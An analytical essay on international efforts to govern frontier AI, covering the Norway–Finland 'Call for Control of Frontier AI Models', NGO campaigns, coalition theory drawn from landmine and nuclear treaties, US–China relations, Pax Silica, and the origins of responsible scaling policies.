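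In late 2025 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI made what it called a pivot from engaging states broadly to persuading people who might influence President Trump, such as Vice President Vance, Steve Bannon, Elon Musk and the pope. It published a 356-page memo that profiles these people and suggests how to persuade each of them. The new approach resembles the parliamentary route, except that it targets a dozen or so advisers and celebrities to win over one decision-maker, Trump.

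The coalition reported all of these figures itself. It had raised $70,000, of which $60,000 came in February 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor to AI safety work. An update from 2026 lists another $45,000 award, which the total doesn't seem to include. Its costs were about $7,500 a month. On a tour of Silicon Valley and Washington in October 2025, the coalition made more than 85 contacts, over four times the 15 to 20 it had expected.

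The coalition's reports on the tour count different things. One counts more than 26 meetings with lab staff and more than 16 researchers and staff in Washington. The next counts 85 contacts, including 23 lab officials and 18 "engagements" with the national security establishment. These figures may be consistent, since one official can attend two meetings, but the second report doesn't identify the other 44 contacts. By autumn 2026 the coalition had "working channels" to four of twelve power brokers, up from possible introductions to two of ten, but it doesn't explain what it means by "working".

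A meeting count shows that an organisation was active and that people were willing to talk to it. If it includes names and ranks, it also shows access. It doesn't show that the officials agreed, passed anything on to their superiors or acted differently afterwards. People accept meetings out of politeness or to find out what a campaign is planning. ControlAI's count of 400 briefings has the same weakness, though its published list of supporters partly makes up for it. A more useful report would include what the NGO asked for at each meeting and whether the officials did it within a set time.

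The coalition deserves some credit for publishing targets that others could check, and $70,000 is very little money for recruiting even one state. It may also be right that no treaty can succeed without Trump. But since the change of course, outsiders have been much less able to tell whether the coalition is succeeding, because states join a coalition publicly, while a private conversation with a president's friend leaves no record.

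### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

When the leaders of Norway and Finland launched their call on 21 September 2026, 20 countries were behind it, their own included. A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models fits on a single page. After a short introduction, which says that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, it makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
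2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

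The first demand is the most specific, but it is addressed to companies, and each company can make testing mandatory only for itself. The leaders don't promise to pass laws requiring testing. The second demand covers the needs that the expertise route is meant to meet, but leaves out who would pay. The third uses the word "explore", so any signatory can still conclude that no new institution is necessary.

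Some of this vagueness was deliberate. Stubb said he would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but he wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing his interview with Politico. He was presumably thinking of Trump. Støre hoped that the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take up the subject because both are more focused than the UN. The call doesn't ask anyone to slow down AI research, although Støre said separately that the most advanced models should be developed only at a pace that keeps them under control.

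### Who signed and who stayed out

News reports give different numbers of signatories. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026), a release from the Finnish president's office, gives the official count of 22 leaders from 20 countries. The list of names published by the Finnish president matches the one from the Norwegian prime minister's office, reproduced in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the 22 names represent 20 countries and one EU institution. Aguirre and DCNews wrote of 22 countries or states, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 and the Commission.

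| Region | Countries at the launch |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain |
| Middle East, Türkiye and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific and North America | Australia, Canada, Singapore |

More than half the signatory countries are European, and over a quarter come from the initiators' neighbourhood, as one would expect if a core group first approaches governments it is already close to. No Latin American country signed at the launch. Some of the "leaders" who signed were not heads of government, since Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

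Other leaders can still add their names. Norway's public broadcaster NRK was reporting 22 signatories a week after the launch, but the official lists date from launch day, so they can't show whether anyone has joined since.

Singapore's reasons for signing probably apply to other middle powers. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the risks cross borders and that countries needed practical ways to build common ground, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute that develops tools for evaluating models, and a state that already provides trusted evaluation becomes more important if more countries want it. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was pleased that OpenAI had just mentioned the institute in an article on safety standards.

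Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, and DCNews added Italy and Poland to the list. Their absence doesn't prove that they opposed the text. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Macron called for stronger controls at the UN and gathered his own signatories for the Paris Call seven weeks later. Teige (2026) reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that Stubb joined that meeting by video. Burnham and Macron may have preferred their own initiatives to signing someone else's, but neither is known to have said so.

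Norway has continued to work with Britain by other means. On 12 November, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the two countries' AI ministers agreed to explore cooperation between their national AI institutes on testing and evaluation, and to look for ways their initiatives could support each other internationally. The statement also covers computing infrastructure and military uses of AI. A government that won't sign a multilateral text may accept parts of it in a bilateral one, where it gets other things in return.

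Guterres welcomed the call on the day it was launched and repeated its third demand almost word for word (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). He returned to the subject two months later in Bridgetown, where he asked for a common framework.

### Where the call came from

On 16 September, Støre said that the heads of three of the largest American AI companies were now warning about developments in their own businesses. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was therefore in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). On the day of the launch, he again described the initiative as a response to concerns from AI company representatives,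 according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

In both accounts, Støre names no NGO or independent expert as having prompted him. The Finnish release cites warnings from researchers, experts and company heads, but it doesn't say that any of them helped write the call. No documented evidence has emerged that an outside body proposed the initiative, drafted its text or recruited its signatories.

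That absence is weak evidence, because governments rarely disclose who sent them ideas. The launch came five days after Støre's interview. Work on the text may have begun earlier, but if it didn't, officials probably relied on proposals already in circulation. Both the red lines campaign and OpenAI's leaders had already proposed an international inspectorate, so the resemblance doesn't show where the idea came from. A politician who wants to persuade others also has a reason to cite executives rather than campaigners, because an executive who warns about his own product is harder to accuse of exaggerating, although some critics think such warnings are good for business.

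The call partly fits the boomerang pattern. Employees and heads of American companies warned about AI, their own president rejected controls, and foreign leaders took up the issue. But Støre followed the warnings in public debate, and nobody is known to have brought them to him to pressure Washington. Stubb also presented the call as an attempt to persuade, saying that guardrails would be in the interest of both the United States and China. Trump dismissed international governance of AI the next day.

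### The critics

*Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) quotes two Norwegian academics who criticised the call's lack of force. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said that a signature from Støre does not control what an American company develops. He accepted that such appeals could help in the long run but thought Europe also needed to innovate more. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, described the call as a promise to want to make rules, with no treaty, obligation or sanctions behind it. Hindustan Times pointed out that governments would still have to negotiate all the details.

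AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin NGO that investigates how automated systems affect people, thought the leaders had misunderstood the problem. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said society was losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the US government to enforce European legislation and existing laws against hacking, and to make developers liable. According to the Swiss financial site cash.ch, he argued that the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

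FLI wanted new laws as well. Responding on 24 September to the various calls made at the UN that week, Aguirre welcomed them and listed what every country should enforce immediately:

- licences that require companies to guarantee safe and controllable systems, both before development and before release
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
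- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems
- exclusion from the market for companies that can't meet basic safety requirements

Four days later, FLI's director of policy, Mark Brakel, responded to the leaders' call by asking for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

AlgorithmWatch is right that enforcing an existing law is usually faster than negotiating a treaty, and the signatories include the president of the European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law. But half of Spielkamp's remedy depends on the American government, which had just rejected international controls. FLI's market exclusion would work best for a large market, since a lab excluded only from Norway would lose little. Several countries acting together could make exclusion expensive for the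 lab, but someone would first have to recruit them.

The vagueness that the critics disliked probably helped the call attract 20 countries so quickly. Germany, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates would probably not have agreed within days on prison terms for executives. However, there is no sign that anyone showed the countries a stronger draft, so nobody knows how many would have refused to sign it. Aguirre's list and the call are compatible, because a government can sign a weak international text and still pass a strong national law. The critics' more serious worry is that leaders will treat signing the text as a substitute for passing the law.

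Norway's government has answered part of this. On the day of the launch, the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, was asked what an appeal changes. He admitted that it was a fair question, but said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the leading research. Støre has conceded that international control can't succeed without the United States and China. Neither he nor Stubb appears to have directly answered AlgorithmWatch or FLI on using existing law or halting recursive self-improvement.

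## Whether a coalition without the United States and China is worth building

The leaders' call went ahead without the United States and China. Its signatories could now try to persuade the two powers, or they could make a firmer agreement among themselves and hope that the powers follow. Campaigners took the second course on landmines and nuclear weapons, and many now want to do the same on autonomous weapons.

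A coalition can include a country's companies even if its government does not join. Arab 48 reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the United States did not. But such a coalition cannot make those companies keep their commitments in the United States.

### The argument in four premises

At the AI Safety Connect session in Delhi, Eileen Donahoe argued that middle powers could shape AI safety by pooling resources, using access to their markets and trying out new regulation. Jaan Tallinn added that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries, according to Digital Watch. The case for starting without the two powers can be set out as four premises, each of which has a serious objection:

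1. Willing states can agree sooner, because they don't have to bargain with governments that reject the aim. The objection is that they agree quickly because they give up very little. Most of the countries behind the leaders' call have no frontier lab, so a promise of restraint from them restrains almost nobody.
2. Their agreement creates a norm or market pressure. But a rule that the strongest states openly reject may never become a norm for those states, and market pressure requires members who would rather go without the best models than accept unsafe ones.
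3. The pressure changes what the holdouts or their companies do. A government that thinks AI will decide its security can put up with a lot of criticism, though, and a company can sell a restricted model abroad while it trains a more dangerous one at home.
4. The change comes in time. Norms have usually taken decades to spread. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, warned in the online magazine Persuasion that within a few years it may take so few resources to build superintelligence that nobody could monitor the work.

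The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 24%. That could still justify the effort, since diplomacy takes few resources compared with the harm it might prevent. But a campaigner should then work on whichever premise is weakest, and getting more signatures mostly helps with the first.

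### How a norm spreads

The second and third premises rely on an idea from Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as "civilised state" or "responsible developer", and divide its life cycle into three stages.

In the first stage, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that something widely accepted is wrong. They usually work through an organisation that gives them a platform, such as an NGO or a UN body. If enough governments agree, a cascade follows. States then adopt the norm largely because other states have and they want legitimacy or esteem, and they need much less pressure from their own citizens. In the last stage, officials and professionals take the norm for granted, and hardly anyone argues about it.

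The tipping point lies between the first two stages. Finnemore and Sikkink thought it rarely comes before a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. That would be 65 of today's 193 UN members, and 20 countries backed the leaders' call at its launch. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, which they illustrated with women's suffrage and landmines.

Finnemore and Sikkink also thought that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if its refusal to adopt the norm would compromise the norm's purpose. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because others respect it, as with South Africa under Nelson Mandela, whose support for the mine ban influenced other African governments.

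For frontier AI, the United States is plainly a critical state, and China very probably is too. The theory gives little reason to expect that a coalition without any critical states could start a cascade, though it doesn't require all of them to join first.

### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

Finnemore and Sikkink assume that governments care what other governments think of them. The economist Scott Barrett worked out what would happen if governments cared only about costs and benefits and no court could make them keep their promises, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and later work.

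In the simplest version, all states are alike. Each coalition member's effort has a cost c to that member and gives every state in the world a benefit b. Because c is larger than b, no state acts alone. In a coalition of k members, each member receives kb. The members avoid a loss only if kb is at least c, so the coalition needs at least c/b members.

Suppose that each member bears a cost, c, of 10 and receives a benefit, b, of 2 for every member of the coalition. The coalition then needs five members, each of which receives 10 and so breaks even. If one left, the remaining four would each receive 8 at a cost of 10 and would give up. The fifth member therefore gains nothing by leaving.

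A sixth state has no such reason to join, because the other five will act without it and joining would cost it 10 for an extra benefit of 2. If six states did sign, any one of them would be 8 better off leaving, so the stable coalition has five members whether the world has ten states or 190. The same reasoning predicts a coalition of three in the earlier example of ten countries, where the cost is 3 and the benefit is 1.

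Now suppose someone pays each member a subsidy of 4, for instance by covering the cost of testing models. A member's own cost falls to 6. Each member adds 2 units of benefit for every state, so an organiser needs only three willing states to start. But a fourth would still stay out, because it would pay 6 to gain 2. The stable coalition therefore shrinks from five members to three, and each state's benefit falls from 10 units to 6.

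The subsidy would have to exceed 8 to bring everyone in, at which point a state would gain from acting even if it acted alone. A penalty of more than 8 for staying out would also work, provided the coalition was large enough to impose it. Barrett's best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and bans trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it. Macron's idea of making market access depend on safety principles is similar. Judging by this model, a coalition that wants to grow should work on access to its markets before the wording of its appeals.

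The assumption that states are equal fits frontier AI badly. If the United States held its labs back, the risk to everyone would change a great deal, but the same step by Iceland would have almost no effect. In Barrett's terms, Iceland's b (the benefit of its restraint) is close to zero, so a coalition of states like Iceland would not be useful however many joined. Iceland's c (the cost of that restraint) is also close to zero, so its signature is weak evidence that it would accept a real cost.

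A few countries without leading labs matter a lot because of their role in making chips. Miotti points out that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of those chips. The Netherlands signed the leaders' call, and its export decisions could affect AI development far more than restraint by any lab in the country.

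### Landmines, the most encouraging case

Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Governments first negotiated in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the consensus forum that now handles autonomous weapons, but in May 1996 they agreed there only to tighten existing limits on mines. That October, Canada invited states to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. States adopted the treaty in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December. It took effect in March 1999 and had 166 parties at its peak in 2025.

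The first premise clearly held. The willing states agreed on a ban in 14 months, after a forum that included every major power had failed to deliver one. Finnemore and Sikkink thought the second held too. They counted about 60 supporting states by May 1997, roughly a third of all states at the time, and described a cascade of support after that.

The United States, China, Russia and India stayed out of the treaty, so the third premise depends on what they did next. The United States has not produced anti-personnel mines since 1997, and since the Gulf War of 1991 it is known to have used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. In 2014 President Obama ruled out their use anywhere except the Korean Peninsula. Campaigners can fairly cite this as a case of a country largely following a treaty it never signed.

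They can't credit the treaty with all of it, however. Congress stopped American exports of mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The later limits have depended on who was president. Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020 and Joe Biden restored them in 2022, then agreed in November 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. The American armed forces also had other weapons that could serve many of the same purposes, so they gave up little by limiting mines. Russia thought it had more to lose, and it has laid mines on a very large scale in Ukraine since 2022.

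That has since damaged the coalition. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced it was suspending its membership, although under the treaty a country at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed.

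One of the two countries that launched the leaders' call on AI has just left the best-known treaty made without the great powers, as have Estonia and Latvia, which also signed the call. All three still believed that mines harm civilians, but they decided it had become too dangerous to give them up next to a neighbour that hadn't. A country that limited its own AI developers might well come to see that as too dangerous if a rival's developers faced no such limits.

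### The nuclear ban

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which began in 2007, borrowed much from the mine campaign. Friendly governments held three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to act, then voted to negotiate a treaty, and states wrote it in under four months of 2017. It passed on 7 July by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

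The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021. It forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to help others do so, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. It had 73 parties in February 2025. When its first review conference opened 21 months later, on 30 November 2026, it had 75, only two more, and 26 further signatories, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

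The 75 states in the treaty make up nearly 39% of UN members, which is past the one-third mark, but there is no sign of a cascade. The absence of critical states explains this much better than the number of members does. None of the nine nuclear powers has joined, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that none planned even to attend the review conference. The president of the General Assembly told the conference that the world still has more than 12,000 warheads and that he expected the number to grow.

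That growth has causes other than the ban, including the end in February of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. Supporters also argue that the ban works slowly, by making nuclear weapons less respectable to investors. In January 2018, for example, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, even though the Dutch government had voted against the treaty. But selling shares doesn't itself reduce the number of warheads. So far the case supports the first premise, slightly supports the second and doesn't support the third.

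The United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and nearly every other country later joined. The treaty has probably done far more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than the later treaty banning them has done to reduce their number. But it let the two powers keep their arsenals while most other members promised never to build nuclear weapons. If middle powers wait for the United States and China to lead on AI, they risk a similar bargain, in which the leaders keep their most capable systems and everyone else accepts inspections.

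### Autonomous weapons, and the price of waiting

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2012. Its supporters have kept the negotiations on autonomous weapons inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the military powers take part. The case therefore shows the drawbacks that keeping those powers involved can have, compared with going ahead without them.

The supporters have not won, despite their numbers. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 wanted a binding treaty soon. But all 128 parties to the CCW had to agree when its Review Conference met in Geneva on 16 November.

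*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the text through the week of negotiations. Early on, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, negotiators had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. The supporters then gave up the promise of a protocol and offered an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

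At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still said that states would negotiate an instrument containing prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and states agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the outcome he describes matches the news reports.

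A group of government experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. Anews reported that the Red Cross thought the conference had missed an opportunity.

Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate filibustering but said the United States had been looking for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one.

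Germany, Türkiye, France, Britain and Japan were among the states that resisted a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. Germany and Türkiye had signed the leaders' call two months earlier. They could endorse human control over AI in general and still oppose a law that would bind their own arms industries. An AI safety coalition should expect some of its members to do the same once a text goes against their own interests.

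Løvold concluded that serious states will have to go elsewhere. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* recalls that they did so to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Norway started that process in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty 15 months later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, says that one on autonomous weapons could be as quick. Bot Mutiny reports that she dismissed an American proposal to spend five years on a mandate.

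A separate treaty would very likely be stronger than anything Russia would accept, but neither the mines in Ukraine nor the nuclear ban gives much reason to think it would restrain Russia. It would be most likely to affect the behaviour of countries like Germany and Türkiye, which make advanced weapons and care about their standing with other governments. Both resisted binding rules in Geneva, so supporters would have to win them over first.

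### How Washington and Beijing act now

The United States objected to joint rules before the current alarm about AI began. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said the administration wanted the United States to build the most powerful AI and stay in the lead, though he also offered partnerships to everyone present, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Trump went further in his UN speech in September 2026, when he rejected international governance of AI.

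Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Trump told reporters the same weekend that he would "rather not integrate" with China, because a country in the lead has no reason to open up its technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He evidently wants to hear about accidents without accepting any limit on development.

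The channel was still not working in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September but that senior officials were still mostly contacting each other directly. Bessent said the two sides would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

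Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China said both governments had promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The published accounts contain no evidence that the channel had begun to operate or that the two sides had agreed on tests. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing had objected. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told The Straits Times that progress was much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip exports (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

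Xi's words were close to those of the leaders' call. He told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The two governments are therefore different kinds of holdout. China signs many general statements on AI and in 2025 proposed its own world AI organisation, while the United States objects in principle to being governed from outside.

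China may be easier to recruit for that reason, but outsiders would learn less from its signature. No summit text it has signed required it to let anyone check a Chinese lab. If China joined and the United States did not, Washington could easily call the coalition a Chinese project. Middle powers may do better to offer both governments the same terms, and to treat the channel between Washington and Beijing as useful in an emergency but not as a replacement for rules that prevent one.

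### Pax Silica and the leverage that remains

The United States is willing to build its own AI coalitions. On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that started in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. The signatories promised to act together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, and to protect ports, energy systems and computer networks.

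Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also signed the leaders' call. The overlap may soon grow. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that an American official expected Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the declaration the following week. According to VOA, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

Governments can belong to both the leaders' call and Pax Silica, but Barrett's model makes Pax Silica's advantage easy to see. Pax Silica can reserve a secure supply of chips for its members, whereas no group can keep the benefits of safer AI to itself. Each country therefore has a reason to join Pax Silica whatever the others do. Economists call a benefit reserved for members a club good, and the leaders' call offers none.

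Pax Silica may also weaken the middle powers' strongest source of leverage, the Dutch and Taiwanese position in chipmaking. Miotti imagines countries that prohibit superintelligence using export controls and sanctions against anyone who tries to build it, and that position would be central to the plan. The San Francisco Declaration opposes economic coercion and disruption of supply chains. A Dutch government that had signed it would find it at least awkward to withhold chipmaking machines to slow down an American lab. The United States could also retaliate, since the American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. Miotti writes that in 2026 Washington used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which forced the company to disable the model.

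Access to consumers is a more practical form of pressure, and there is already some evidence of this in AI. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps companies comply with EU law, but Meta refused. A large market can therefore influence some American labs without Washington's help, although the code asked for much that the signatories said they were already doing. No other potential member could offer or withhold as much market access as the EU, but according to Arab 48 it had no official representative at the meeting that produced the Paris Call.

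Countries that belong to both groups, such as Singapore and Australia, could also work through Pax Silica, which is setting up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. The United States will take part in them. These countries could propose common testing of frontier models there as a security measure, which might appeal to a US administration that dislikes the word "governance". China would be absent, and there is no evidence yet that the other members would agree to discuss the proposal.

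## Recruiting AI companies

Governments can threaten to bar AI labs from their markets, but most of the safety promises labs have made so far were voluntary. Labs made them despite the risk that a rival that promised nothing would overtake them. NGOs and experts who want more such promises need to know why a company would take that risk, and which of its reasons outsiders can strengthen.

### Why a lab would hold itself back

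Suppose, again with invented numbers, that thorough safety testing delays a new model by two months. The lab loses 2 units of sales during the delay and another 5 because customers switch to rivals. But testing also prevents accidents that would have cost it 3 units in lawsuits and lost trust. A lab that tests alone ends up 4 units worse off. If all its rivals test too, it doesn't lose customers to them and ends up 1 unit better off. It can therefore sincerely support a rule for everyone and still refuse to follow that rule alone. It would also be tempted to break the rule, because a lab that skipped the tests could take customers from all the others.

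Companies' wish to bind their competitors helped to protect the ozone layer. In 1986 DuPont and other American makers of chlorofluorocarbons publicly supported international limits, partly because they expected limits at home and didn't want foreign producers to be exempt. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI similarly asked the G7 leaders in France for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told them, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He may well have meant it, but a common standard would also put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than one it followed alone.

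An NGO can draft a rule that several companies could accept and take it to each in turn, though it can't bind a company's rivals to follow it. This approach is useful because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree among themselves to delay their products.

Outsiders have more influence over a company's fear of stricter law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, found that American firms cut toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, apparently to head off regulation. Labs have also learned to fear rules that arrive without warning. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had to take its newest models offline under an order it thought unjustified. A Haber reported that the signatories of the Paris Call agreed on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework,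 and after that order a lab might want one in its own interest.

Customers are harder for an NGO to reach, because few are likely to know or ask how a lab tested its model. Parents may be an exception. On the day of the Paris Call, Macron said that companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before offering a model to children, according to Journal du Net. For catastrophic risks, the developers in the Paris Call promised outside evaluation only where appropriate.

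An AI company's reputation matters to its customers, investors and job applicants, and NGOs can affect it by publishing criticism or comparisons. But outsiders can probably reach a lab's own researchers most easily, since many of them belong to the same networks as the staff of safety organisations. Managers have a reason to listen to these researchers because they are scarce and expensive to replace.

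### Scaling policies, from an NGO to Seoul

Under a scaling policy, a company's next steps depend on what its models can do. For example, a lab might promise that if a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, it will block such requests and protect the model against theft before releasing it. If it can't do that, it will stop. These policies appeal to labs because they don't require stopping now, and a lab that believes the danger is far off can sign without expecting to lose anything soon.

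The idea has an unusually well-documented origin. METR was then called ARC Evals and belonged to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California. It had already tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources. On 26 September 2023 it published its proposal for "responsible scaling policies", which asked each developer to settle five things:

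1. which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue under its current safeguards
2. what safeguards it has, and which capabilities they are good enough for
3. how it will test for those capabilities, and how often
4. what it will do if a model goes past the limit, including pausing if necessary
5. how outsiders can check that it follows the policy and doesn't quietly change it

Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September, but in its announcement it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its approach. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, adapted from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each higher level required stronger security and stricter conditions for release, and the company promised to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities.

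British ministers then asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies ahead of the Bletchley summit. The government's Frontier AI Taskforce had named ARC Evals as a partner early that September. On 27 October the government issued a guide to good practice, and the first of its nine headings was "responsible capability scaling". Several labs published their responses before the summit. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger thezvi described scaling policies as Bletchley's practical focus.

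OpenAI published a policy of this kind in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Four days later, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They included the best-known American labs, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to publish its policy before the next summit, in France. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

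This is much better evidence of influence than a campaign's own account, because the first company to adopt the idea said where it came from. The Taskforce's partnership with ARC Evals is also a plausible route by which the idea reached government. METR didn't invent every part of it, though. In May 2023 a group led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, with co-authors from several labs and the Alignment Research Center, had already argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that tests for dangerous capabilities should guide decisions about training and release. It also helped that METR's proposal let labs keep working. None of them had stopped when the pause letter asked them to six months earlier.

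The idea became weaker as more companies accepted it. METR wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a company was following its policy, but at Seoul the companies only had to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics were involved. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so a careless lab could comply by setting them high.

### What happened to the promise to stop

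The Seoul signatories were due to present their policies in Paris in February 2025, but not all of them had published one by then. The French organisers left that follow-up out of the summit programme, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Participants instead arranged presentations of company policies at short notice in hotels around the city, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Voluntary reporting at a summit evidently depends on the host's willingness to include it.

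Legislators were more interested. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, finished in July 2025, calls on developers of the riskiest models to write a safety framework with risk tiers. California passed a law that September requiring large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Within about two years, METR's proposal had become a legal duty in the state where several of the leading labs are based. But the law largely lets companies decide what goes in the framework, and it doesn't require anyone to pause.

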